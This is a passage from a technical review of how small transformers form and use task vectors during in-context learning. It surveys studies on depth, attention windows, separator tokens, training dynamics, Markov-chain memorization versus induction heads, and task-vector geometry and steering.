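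Neither effect is inevitable. The three-layer model had the same full attention and the same long prompts, yet the procedure selected layer 2 throughout. Whatever causes the decline must depend on what the extra layers allow the model to do.

### Wider hidden states

Yang and colleagues compared hidden states of width 64 and 256 in models with four, six and eight layers. The wider models had weaker task encodings for linear and sinusoidal regression but clearer ones for token offset.

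Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for regression as for depth, which is that a larger model can learn a shortcut, such as approximating the least-squares solution in one pass, without storing the task. In the offset task, the model works with learned vectors that represent the numbers 0 to 999. They hypothesise that this makes a shortcut harder to learn, so the model has to store $a$ and $b$, and that a wider model has more room to store them.

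The shortcut explanation suits linear regression better than sinusoidal regression, because ordinary least squares on the inputs doesn't solve the nonlinear $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$. The six-layer results fit this well, since the sinusoidal model kept a clear encoding and the linear one did not. But it is unclear why extra width weakens the encoding on the sinusoidal task too. The wide model may have learned some other direct method, or it may store the task in a form that this test cannot move.

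For token offset, a simpler explanation is also possible. A width of 64 may make it hard for the model to represent a thousand separate tokens and learn their arithmetic. A wider model might then do better with a pasted vector because it has learned the whole task better, including how to apply the rule to a new number. Better transfer would not by itself show that the extra width went into storing the rule.

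### Limiting attention to nearby tokens

If direct computation from the whole prompt displaces the task vector, restricting the model's access to the prompt should bring the vector back. Yang and colleagues tried this with sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to itself and a few tokens immediately before it. They used windows of three, five and seven tokens. A window of three is enough in principle, because each output needs to combine only its own input with the task information stored at the previous output, and the next input then needs to read only the result.

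The restriction strengthened the encoding. With six inputs and five layers, the encoding in the ordinary model faded after a few demonstrations, but all three window sizes kept it stable as the prompt grew. The restriction also made in-context predictions slightly worse. Larger windows reduced this loss of accuracy but weakened transfer, and the restriction did not guarantee a stable encoding in every setting. The experiments covered models with three to five layers for six inputs, and five to seven layers for nine inputs.

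Part of the stability follows from the design. Each layer extends a position's reach by the window size minus one, so a model with $L$ layers and a window of $s$ tokens can base its prediction on at most

$$\frac{L\,(s-1)}{2}$$

demonstrations. For five layers and a window of three, that is the last five. Once the prompt is longer than this, adding demonstrations replaces old information with new and does not increase the amount the model can use. A state near the end of a long prompt is then in much the same situation as one near the end of a short prompt, and one would expect it to transfer about equally well.

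The formula also indicates how much error a short window can add. A three-layer model with a window of three sees only the last three demonstrations, which leave three of the six dimensions of $w$ undetermined. Even an ideal predictor given the cluster would have an expected squared error of $3\sigma^2$, or about 0.19 for $\sigma = 1/4$. That is small compared with the error from guessing, but close to that of the pasted vector in the ordinary model. With a window of seven, the same model can use nine demonstrations, which removes this lower bound on the error.

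The narrow windows also make the zero-shot prompt more like the contexts the model sees in training. With a window of three, an input always attends to itself and two earlier tokens, one of which is the previous output. Pasting a state at $z$ recreates most of this arrangement. Some of the improvement in transfer may therefore come from the model using the pasted state better, even if the state contains no more information about the task. Still, the experiment shows that a modest change to the architecture can make a task encoding easier to move, with no change to the loss.

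### The effect of a separator token

The format of the prompt mattered more than any other factor. Hendel and colleagues had found their task vectors at the arrow between input and output. Yang and colleagues trained their three-layer model on six-input regression with three formats, writing $z$ for the special token:

| Format | Prompt with demonstrations | State taken from | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
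| Leading token only | z, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … | Last output | Better than guessing |
| Separator only | x₁, z, y₁, x₂, z, y₂, … | Last separator | Chance |
| Leading token and separator | z, x₁, z, y₁, x₂, z, y₂, … | Last output | Chance |

None of the four extraction methods found an encoding in the formats with a separator. Yang and colleagues also examined the model directly in the separator-only format. Its states at the separator were almost identical across tasks and numbers of demonstrations. The layer 2 attention map lacked the earlier pattern, in which inputs attended to the previous task token and task tokens attended to one another.

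Transfer is harder to achieve in the separator-only format. The model makes its prediction at the separator after the query, so pasting a state there erases any information about the query already stored at that position. In a three-layer model, if the state is pasted after layer 2, only one layer remains to read the query again and compute the answer. Transfer could therefore fail even if the state encodes the task. This does not explain the result in the third format, where transfer was still at chance even though the state was taken from an output and pasted into the leading token, as in the successful format.

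Yang and colleagues hypothesise that a language model can summarise the task at an arrow because its training text contained many arrows. For a model trained from scratch, the separator has no prior meaning and may only provide an extra position for computation. They add that their model doesn't need a separator to tell inputs from outputs, because the two always alternate. This explains why the separator might be useless, but not why adding it removes the encoding from the outputs. One possible reason is that the model learns a different way of moving information between tokens, because predictions now come from the separator's position instead of the input's.

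The comparison covers one problem size and one depth, three layers, which was the best depth for the format without a separator. A model might need more layers, or a different number of inputs, to form a task vector when each demonstration takes three tokens. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* finds by theoretical analysis that task vectors emerge in linear transformers, a simplified kind of transformer, trained on prompts with three tokens per demonstration, so separators do not rule out task vectors in general.

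## How task encodings form as training proceeds

Yang and colleagues tested models after training. Two other groups saved checkpoints of small transformers during training, so they could see when an encoding appeared and what else changed at that point.

### Sparse regression with four groups of inputs

The first study, by Han and colleagues, is the source of the earlier example of patching between tasks. It also appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Abstractions* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024). The 16 inputs are divided into four fixed, non-overlapping groups of four, and the output is $w \cdot x$ plus a little noise. For every prompt, the researchers choose one group at random, draw its four weights from a standard normal distribution and set the other twelve weights to zero. The task latent therefore has two levels, the active group and the exact weights. The analysis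 of hidden states concerns only the group.

The 12-layer model sees up to 20 demonstrations per prompt. Training took 80,000 steps of 128 prompts each. (The main text gives a width of 128 and an appendix gives 256. The reported total of 9.5 million parameters fits 256.)

Knowing the groups makes the problem much easier. Leaving noise aside, a model that treats all 16 weights as unknown needs 16 demonstrations to determine them, while one that knows the active group needs four. Nothing in the prompt names the group, but one extra demonstration is enough to identify it. Consider a smaller version with four inputs, where either the first two or the last two matter, and the true weights are $(2, -1, 0, 0)$. The first two demonstrations are

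$$(1,0,1,1) \to 2, \qquad (0,1,1,0) \to -1$$

Weights 2 and −1 on the first group fit both demonstrations, and weights −1 and 3 on the second group fit them equally well. A third demonstration, $(1,1,0,1) \to 1$, rules out the second group, whose weights would have predicted 3. In the full problem, the fifth demonstration distinguishes the groups.

### Three drops in the loss

Han and colleagues marked three phases in which the loss fell, and compared the hidden states at layer 5 in each.

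In the first phase, the model's predictions resembled those of a 16-dimensional weighted LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty on large weights favours solutions with many zeros. LASSO uses the fact that most weights are zero, but not that the nonzero weights come in fixed groups.

In the second phase, the hidden states for one group moved away from the rest, and the model began to solve prompts from that group as a regression on four inputs. The other three groups stayed together. By the third phase, all four groups had separate hidden states, and the error approached the lowest possible for four-dimensional regression. In the finished model, the separation was visible only from layer 5 onwards.

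The two changes line up only roughly in time. Han and colleagues place the abrupt drop for the first group at about epoch 10 (an epoch is a block of training steps). They say that separation starts to appear at epoch 20 in their plots of the hidden states, but those plots cover only epochs 5, 20 and 100. The two changes happened in the same part of training, but there are too few snapshots to tell which came first.

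The other three groups had two smaller drops, at about epochs 10 and 40. The first came at the same time as the first group's large drop, before the model could tell the other three apart. This is probably because a model that can recognise the first group can also detect when a prompt doesn't belong to it. For those prompts, the model can ignore four inputs, which leaves twelve candidate weights instead of sixteen.

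All four groups are equally difficult, so the order in which the model learns them must come from chance, such as the random initial weights. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, one group's loss again fell before the others' in two runs, but in the third all four fell together. With six groups of four in 24 dimensions, the model took much longer. It learned one group after around 100 epochs and a second after around 200, and it did not distinguish the other four until around epoch 300.

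In a different synthetic setting, *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) also describes small transformers that learn in stages, whose circuits first memorize examples and later infer the underlying task.

### Patching in the middle and at the end

The patching test described earlier replaces the model's own layer 5 state with the average state for one group. At epoch 20, only the first group had separated from the others. Swapping averages among the other three groups lowered the error slightly or had no effect, while swapping between the first group and any of the three raised it sharply. By convergence, every swap between groups raised the error.

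Han and colleagues conclude that the model had two prediction methods at epoch 20 and four at the end of training. The harmful swaps are good evidence that the later layers respond to the group information in layer 5. The harmless swaps are less informative, because if three groups have nearly the same average state, swapping their averages changes very little, whatever the later layers can do.

### Do the encoding and its use develop together?

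Han and colleagues call the formation of separate hidden states "task encoding" and the use of those states to select a method "task decoding". They argue that the two emerge together during training and depend on each other. They add that the two may also reinforce each other, but say this needs further investigation.

The patching results establish a dependence within the model at two points in training, but they do not show how the group information or the later layers' use of it developed. Judged by the loss, the two would seem to appear together even if one had been forming for some time, because the loss can fall only once both are in place. To find out whether one drives the other, an experimenter would have to change one and measure the effect on the other.

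Han and colleagues came closer to this with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In one set of tasks, the model had to infer a logical operation on binary numbers, such as AND or XOR, from four demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the first ten layers or the last ten and measured decodability in a middle layer. Decodability is the share of hidden states whose task can be correctly identified from their nearest neighbours.

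| Llama 3.1 8B on logical operations | Decodability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.43 | 26% |
| First ten layers trained | 0.85 | 90% |
| Last ten layers trained | 0.43 | 66% |

Training the early layers improved both the encoding and the accuracy, which supports the view that a poor encoding had been limiting performance. Training the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, even though it could not affect decodability, which Han and colleagues measured at an earlier layer. A model can therefore get much better at using an encoding while the encoding stays the same, at least if it already has a partial one.

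Decodability and accuracy also rose together across training checkpoints of another language model, OLMo 7B, but gradually, without the abrupt steps seen in the small model.

### Tasks that stay merged

Separate encodings did not form for every set of tasks. In one variant, Han and colleagues used eight groups of inputs. Four groups overlapped within one half of the 16 inputs, and the other four overlapped within the other half. At about epoch 5, the loss fell steeply, with the same curve for all eight groups, and the hidden states split into two clusters, one for each half. The groups within each half remained mixed.

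Han and colleagues suggest that the model develops a shared method for overlapping groups. This is plausible, since finding the right half already removes eight of the sixteen inputs, and telling overlapping groups apart removes fewer. But the loss curve for this experiment covers 50 epochs, and the model with six separate groups needed about 300 to distinguish them all, so some of the overlapping groups might have separated with longer training.

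A second variant mixed linear, sparse linear, quadratic and leaky ReLU regression in equal parts. In leaky ReLU regression, the output is $w \cdot x$ when that value is positive and a fixed fraction of it when negative. The model learned every kind except quadratic. In figures that Han and colleagues posted during peer review, decodability at layer 6 barely changed over training, and the hidden states never separated by kind of regression.

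(An appendix to the published paper describes this experiment differently, as a mixture of linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression with clearly separate encodings. The posted figures and the paper's own head-pruning results both concern the mixture of four.)

Their explanation is that a single method solves all three kinds of task the model learned, so the model does not need to encode which one it is given. They point out that a model can handle leaky ReLU by running ordinary linear regression and rescaling according to sign. They also cite *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), which found that different in-context tasks share a common structure and that training on several at once speeds up learning.

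However, the rescaling depends on the kind of task. If the fixed fraction is a tenth, an output of −0.1 means that $w \cdot x$ is −0.1 in a linear prompt but −1 in a leaky ReLU prompt. A model that treats both prompts identically must get at least one of them somewhat wrong. If the model solves both accurately, it needs some information about which kind it has, and the tests may have missed it. The decodability score is based on a state's nearest neighbours. If hidden states vary mainly with the weights $w$, those neighbours will come from prompts with similar weights, whatever the kind of regression. A linear decoder could still find a direction that distinguishes the kinds.

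To test their explanation, Han and colleagues removed the model's attention heads one at a time and measured how much the error rose. In the original task with four groups, particular heads in layer 5 mattered for particular groups, such as one head for the first group and another for the third. In the mixture, the same heads mattered for linear, sparse and leaky ReLU regression, which they take as direct evidence that these tasks are structurally indistinguishable.

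The contrast supports a largely shared method, but "indistinguishable" is too strong. Removing any single head from the mixture model had little effect, so there was little pattern to compare. Three tasks could also share all their attention heads and differ in what the feed-forward blocks do afterwards. In the original task, the specialised heads are in the layer where the groups first separate, so they may help to identify the group rather than carry out a separate regression for it.

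### A task vector built from pairs of symbols

The second study follows an encoding step by step through a much smaller model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from ten distinct symbols. A Markov chain generates each sequence, so the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, and a 10 × 10 table of these probabilities defines the chain. They draw $K$ tables at random before training, keep them fixed, and generate every training sequence from one of them. The task latent is the choice of table. The sequences have no separate inputs and outputs, but each pair of neighbouring symbols works like a demonstration, and the latest symbol works like a query.

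The models have 64-dimensional hidden states and one attention head per layer, and the sequences are up to 256 symbols long. Gibson and colleagues compared the models with several ideal predictors, of which two matter most here. One counts. If the current symbol has occurred $n$ times before, and symbol $\tau$ came next on $m$ of those occasions, it gives $\tau$ a probability of

$$\frac{m + 1}{n + 10}$$

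The other predictor identifies which of the $K$ tables produced the sequence and looks up the answer in that table. With 128 tables, it is close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while counting needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. But identification works only for tables seen in training, which is why Gibson and colleagues call it memorization, though the model memorizes the tables rather than the sequences.

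In models that use identification, they traced the following steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous symbol to each position.
2. The first feed-forward block turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence.
4. The second feed-forward block combines the average with the current symbol and predicts the next one.

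The average is the task vector:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}$$

The second attention layer adds the task vector to the hidden state, so the vector forms partway through a layer. In a test that copies hidden states only between complete layers, the vector would already be mixed with other information, and copying it after the second layer would be too late to influence the prediction at another position.

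Step 2 has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were the sum of one vector for the first symbol and one for the second, its average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. The averages for ABABABAB and AABBAABB would then be almost the same, because each sequence contains four As and four Bs, although A is always followed by B in the first and only about half the time in the second. If each of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB has its own vector, the averages differ clearly. Attention can only form weighted sums, so this step needs the feed-forward block.

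### Evidence that the model uses the vector

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing the signal along each connection between parts of the model with its average over many sequences. They kept the connections where this replacement changed the predictions most. A version of the model with 32 chains worked reasonably well with only those connections, but versions with 64 and 128 chains needed many more, so the four steps are a simplified account of the larger cases.

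The patching result holds in those cases too. Gibson and colleagues ran the model on a sequence from chain A, saved the output of the second attention layer at every position, and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain B. The model then predicted as if it had inferred the table from the chain A sequence and applied it to the current symbol of the chain B sequence. Patching from chain B into chain A had the corresponding effect.

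The vector also came from a single sequence, which was not enough in Yang and colleagues' regression model. One likely reason is that the Markov model only has to choose from a finite list of tables, so small errors in the vector don't matter as long as it stays closer to the right table than to any other.

Gibson and colleagues also followed the vector through training. Early on, vectors from different chains formed diffuse, overlapping clouds, and later they formed distinct clusters. To measure this, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the vector and the identity of the chain, which is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the chain:

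$$I(k; \varphi) = H(\varphi) - H(\varphi \mid k)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $k$ is the chain. The maximum is $\log_2 K$, or 5 bits for 32 chains, which a vector reaches when it always identifies the chain. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training. It rests on simplifying assumptions, including that the second attention layer averages evenly and that each chain's vectors follow a normal distribution. Gibson and colleagues left the 64-chain model out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, which they attribute to the method.

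A vector that identifies the chain could be a compressed copy of the pair frequencies or a label for one of the stored tables. Evidence from linear decoders favoured the label. Gibson and colleagues trained reference models to encode either pair frequencies or chain identity, then compared the transformer's vectors with those of both kinds of model. When the number of chains was small enough for the model's width, the transformer's vectors encoded chain identity better than the pair-frequency models' vectors did. They never encoded pair frequencies better than the identity models' vectors did.

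The location of the task vector changed during training. At an earlier stage, models with few chains identified the chain from the frequencies of single symbols, and the task vector was the output of the first attention layer. Patching that output also made the models switch chains. As the models learned to use pairs of symbols, the task vector moved to the second layer. A test at one fixed location could therefore miss an encoding that exists elsewhere at that stage of training.

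### When the task vector wins

The same architecture can instead learn to count, using a mechanism called an induction head. The second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. It looks up only the information needed for the current symbol, without summarizing the whole task. Which mechanism appears depends on the number of chains.

| Number of chains | During training | With enough training |
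|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | No induction head forms | Task vector |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The induction head forms first | Task vector replaces it |
| Above about 7,000 | The induction head forms | Induction head remains |

The lower threshold is the outcome of a race. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorization slows down as their number grows. Gibson and colleagues describe the model's prediction as a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

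$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\, \hat\pi_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, \hat\pi_b$$

Training increases the weight of whichever circuit predicts better. The other circuit then receives a weaker training signal, because that signal scales with the circuit's weight, so a small early lead can grow. In 64 runs that used 94 chains and differed only in their random seeds, the induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 steps.

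Gibson and colleagues tested two interventions, and both shifted the threshold as this account predicts. In the first, they slowed the rate at which the first layer learned to attend to the previous symbol by a factor of ten, which delayed the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold. In the second, they gave the second feed-forward block the true identity of the chain, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

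The second intervention also bears on the question of cause that Han and colleagues left open. Given a ready-made encoding, the model learned to make memorized predictions sooner, so having to form the encoding had been delaying the part of the model that uses it. Gibson and colleagues did not test the opposite case, in which the model starts with a working decoder and has to learn the encoding.

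The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting how the time needed to overtake the induction head grows with the number of chains. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains that the models memorized gives about 5,000. To find what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that contains only the task-vector circuit. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs barely changed the number of chains at which memorization stopped being worthwhile, but removing a layer from the part that reads the vector cut that number about tenfold. Storing the tables and retrieving the right one is therefore harder than working out which chain produced the sequence.

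The simplified network could also handle new chains, but only when it had trained on very many chains and its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in the table. It then read the probabilities from the vector and predicted about as well as counting does. When trained on fewer chains, it identified stored tables instead, even if the vector had enough dimensions for all 100 entries.

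## How the set of training tasks shapes the encoding

Gibson and colleagues' models either identified a stored table or counted symbols, depending on how many tables they had trained on. Yan and colleagues looked for a similar difference in the geometry of the hidden states. In transformers trained on only three tasks, each task had its own direction, and a hidden state moved towards the correct task's direction as the context grew. Models trained on many more tasks could also handle tasks they had never seen, using other directions nearly perpendicular to the directions for the training tasks.

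The experiments use three kinds of data:

- **Dice.** A task is a six-sided die with its own odds, and a sequence is a list of its rolls.
- **Linear regression.** A task is a weight vector with six entries, and each output contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- **Markov chains.** A task is a table of transition probabilities between six symbols.

The dice and Markov models have 6 layers and the regression model has 16, all with hidden states of width 128. In the basic experiments, Yan and colleagues draw three tasks at random before training, and every training sequence comes from one of them.

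### A task vector as an average

Hendel's task vector is whatever hidden state passes the pasting test. Yan and colleagues define theirs without reference to any test. If $z$ is the task, $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ in some layer, and $\mu_t$ is the average of $h_t$ over all tasks, the task vector for task $k$ is

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\big)$$

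A task vector is the average hidden state for the task after a long context, minus the overall average. In practice, the task average covers many sequences and roughly 15 to 30 positions near the end of each. In regression, it includes only the input positions, where the model has to predict the output. The task vectors sum to zero, so when there are three tasks, their vectors form the corners of a triangle around the origin, in a plane within the 128-dimensional space.

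One can compute such averages in any layer where they stabilise, whether or not the model uses them. Yan and colleagues therefore state four properties that the hidden states should have if the model works by recognising its training tasks. Here $s_t$ is the current token and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector that depends only on that token.

1. The state settles. After a long context, the task and the current token determine the hidden state almost completely: $\mathbb{E}\,\|h_t - \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z, s_t]\|^2 \to 0$.
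2. Task and token add up. After a long context, $h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$, so the task contributes the same vector whatever the current token is.
3. Short contexts give mixtures. Earlier in the sequence, $h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$, where the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and sum to one.
4. The weights are probabilities of tasks. Each $\beta_{t,k}$ is close to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of task $k$ given the tokens so far.

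### Three dice and three rolls

Suppose a model has trained on three dice, all equally common in training. Die A lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Die B is the same, but with one in place of six. Die C lands on four, five and six with probability 1/4 each, and on the other faces with probability 1/12 each.

The posterior for each die is the product of the probabilities it gives to the rolls, divided by the sum of the three products. For the rolls 6, 4, 6, the product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 for die A, 0.001 for die B and about 0.0156 for die C. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0416, gives the last row of this table.

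| Rolls so far | Die A | Die B | Die C | Chance that the next roll is a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 6, 4 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 6, 4, 6 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

If the four properties hold, the hidden state after the third roll is

$$h_3 \approx \mu_3 + 0.60\,\theta_A + 0.02\,\theta_B + 0.38\,\theta_C + \nu_6$$

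Before the first roll, the weights are equal and the task vectors cancel, so the state is at the centre of the triangle. The 6 moves it towards A, the 4 moves it towards C, and the second 6 moves it back towards A. After a hundred rolls of die A, it would almost certainly be very close to corner A. To predict the next roll, later layers only have to look up each die's odds and mix them using these weights. Yan and colleagues prove that two further transformer blocks are enough for this step, but they don't prove that training finds such a solution.

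### Do the models have these properties?

Yan and colleagues tested whether the state settles by measuring how much of the variance in hidden states the task and current token leave unexplained. They tested whether the effects of task and token are additive by measuring interaction, or the share of the explained variance that depends on particular combinations of the two. The figures below are for the last position in the sequence, with layers numbered from zero.

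| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, unexplained | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Dice, interaction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov chains, unexplained | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Markov chains, interaction | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
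| Regression, unexplained | 7.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Regression, interaction | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The current token alone can account for most of the variance, so the small unexplained share in every layer doesn't show that every layer encodes the task. In the Markov model, Yan and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining variance the task explains once the current symbol and the model's output are known. The task explained only 3–5% in the first two layers, about 70% in layers 2 and 3, and 42% in the last layer.

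The interaction appears in the last Markov layers because the next symbol depends on the table and the current symbol together, so a hidden state close to the output has to contain the combination. With dice, the current roll has no effect on the next one, and the interaction stays near zero. The additive picture therefore applies mainly to the middle layers.

In most layers, mixtures of task vectors also fitted the hidden states closely throughout the sequence, although they explained only 60% and 52% of the variance in the last two layers of the Markov model. The mixture weights also followed the posterior. In layer 3 of the Markov model, the chain with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at essentially every position tested. A linear fit from the weights explained 98% of the variance in the posterior, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length.

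A method that used no task labels recovered the same task vectors. It removed the effect of the current token, applied principal component analysis and clustered the results. The triangle is therefore not an artifact of averaging by task label.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a closely related geometry. A hidden Markov model generates tokens while moving between hidden states, and transformers trained on those tokens represent the probabilities of these states as a point in a similar shape. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainty is instead about which task generated the whole sequence.

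### Steering between tasks

Matching the posterior doesn't prove that the model uses these weights. To test this, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that lies in the task plane with a random mixture and left everything else alone. If $P$ projects a vector onto the plane and $\alpha^*_k$ are the new weights, the new state is

$$h_t' = \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha^*_k\,\theta_k + (I - P)(h_t - \mu_t)$$

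They made this change at every position in one layer and compared the model's output with the ideal prediction for the new mixture. For dice and Markov chains, they measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal.

| Distance from the new mixture's prediction | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Dice (KL divergence) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains (KL divergence) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
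| Regression (root mean squared error) | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The regression result is the weakest of the three, because an error of 1.1 is still about twice the noise in the outputs. Some information about the original task may remain in the part of the state that the intervention does not change.

Steering the Markov model depends on matching each task vector to its own chain, not only on staying in the plane the vectors span. Swapping two of the task vectors left a divergence of 0.14, and assigning all three to the wrong chains left 0.20, close to the divergence without steering. Yan and colleagues also tested whether the model simply picks the most likely task. Predicting from that task alone left a divergence of 0.09, worse than the 0.06 from steering to the mixture, so the later layers do respond to the proportions of the tasks.

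The evidence for posterior weights is less convincing in language models. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of statements from one of three personas. For the "psychopathy" persona, the weight on its vector rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.60 with 16 and 0.95 with 128. When they mixed statements from two personas in a list of 32, each persona's weight rose almost linearly with its share of the statements.

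They treat this as a sign of graded belief, but a posterior should not be linear in the proportion. If each statement were just twice as likely under its own persona as under the other, a list with 24 statements from one and 8 from the other would favour the first by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, to one. An average of the statements would explain the linear pattern better. For the small models, the comparison with an exact posterior makes averaging a much less plausible explanation.

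### Why three task vectors can't cover a new task

Suppose the model with dice A, B and C meets a new die that always lands on three. Each of the known dice lands on three at most a tenth of the time, so a model that only mixes those dice can never give another three a probability above 0.1, however many threes come up. A model that instead counts outcomes using Gibson and colleagues' rule, adapted to six faces, gives another three a probability of (20 + 1)/(20 + 6), or 81%, after twenty threes in a row.

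For regression, the corresponding choice is between two estimates of the weights. Let $R_k$ be the total squared error that training task $w_k$ makes on the demonstrations, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $X$ and $y$ the inputs and outputs so far. Then

$$\hat w_{\text{known}} = \frac{\sum_k e^{-R_k/2\sigma^2}\, w_k}{\sum_k e^{-R_k/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

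The first is a mixture of the training tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The second is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise, and it works for any weight vector.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) that the number of training tasks determines which estimate a transformer's predictions resemble. With up to about 64 tasks, their model performed like the mixture and couldn't solve new tasks, but with many more tasks it could. When they trained a smaller model on more than roughly 2,900 tasks, its learning curves looked much like those for an unlimited supply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several settings, including draws from urns.

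This is odd because the mixture always has the lowest training loss. Every training sequence comes from a known task, so a model that can solve new tasks has not fully minimised that loss.

### Is it the number of tasks that matters?

To get both kinds of behaviour in one model, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three "major" tasks and divided the other 10% among up to 1,024 "minor" tasks. They then tested the models on new tasks. The Markov model's predictions overall switched from resembling retrieval to resembling counting when training included about 150 minor tasks. A narrower model, with width 32, switched at about 32 minor tasks, and one with width 512 switched at nearly 400.

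Adding minor tasks in this design also leaves less training data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data constant, the model still relied on retrieval with 256 minor tasks, whereas it had previously switched away from retrieval at that number. They conclude that the shrinking data per task, not the number of tasks, drives the change. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the model's preference for retrieval weakened between 64 and 256 tasks even with constant shares. They also could not keep the shares constant with 1,024 tasks, because the minor tasks would have needed more than 100% of the training data.

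Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a different account for linear regression. They analysed kernel machines, simpler models that learn a weighted combination of fixed features, and found that these learn the mixture solution in stages. An early stage depends on the sum

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The product $y\,x$ averages to $w$ when the inputs are standard normal, so this sum roughly predicts the answer for any $w$, whether or not it appeared in training. On this account, the model generalizes at an early stage of memorization, before it learns the finer details that pull its estimates towards individual training tasks.

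The important factor should therefore be how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, because a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. A larger random sample of tasks usually resembles one more closely, which would explain why the number of tasks seems so important.

Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. They adjusted the sets of tasks to have the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis, a measure that depends on fourth powers. Models trained on sets with ordinary kurtosis began to memorize first, and those trained on sets with reduced kurtosis began later. The model trained on a set with the kurtosis removed kept generalizing for the whole training run. In a simpler network with fixed features, four carefully placed tasks in three dimensions were enough to produce general learning, with no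 memorization after a billion samples.

So the number of tasks can't be the whole explanation, at least in regression. In both studies, more training on the same tasks favoured retrieval. But Yan and colleagues' models resembled retrieval early and general learning later, whereas Turnbull and Simon's generalised first. The three major tasks probably explain much of this difference, because they supplied most of the training data and a model could learn them quickly.

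### General learning in perpendicular directions

A model that can predict any die needs to represent five free numbers, because the six probabilities sum to one. The task plane has room for two. Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the hidden states for new tasks must move from the task plane, or from its equivalent when there are more major tasks:

$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{\,d_0/k_\star} - 1}$$

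Here $d_0$ is the number of free dimensions in the predictions, $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, $\delta$ is the prediction error, and $L$ limits how sharply the output can change with the hidden state. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the problem. The bound is informative when $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$. For dice the ratio $d_0/k_\star$ is only 2.5, so the bound may not guarantee any distance. The bound also doesn't imply that the extra directions have to be perpendicular.

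In the experiments, the directions the model used for new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the task plane. As the number of minor tasks grew, the plane explained less of the hidden states for new tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Yan and colleagues therefore searched the Markov model at different stages of training for the directions that mattered most for new tasks, without requiring them to be perpendicular to anything. Early in training, these directions overlapped the task plane five to nine times as much as random directions would. The overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks, so the separation developed during training.

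They then tested the two sets of directions by suppressing each in turn. For the perpendicular set, they used minor tasks to find the directions whose suppression did the most damage, and left the task plane and the directions for the current token untouched. The percentages give the resulting increase in loss as a share of the improvement that context normally brings, so 100% means the model has lost everything it gained from the context.

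| Data | Directions suppressed | Damage on major tasks | Damage on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task plane | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Perpendicular | 4% | 96% |
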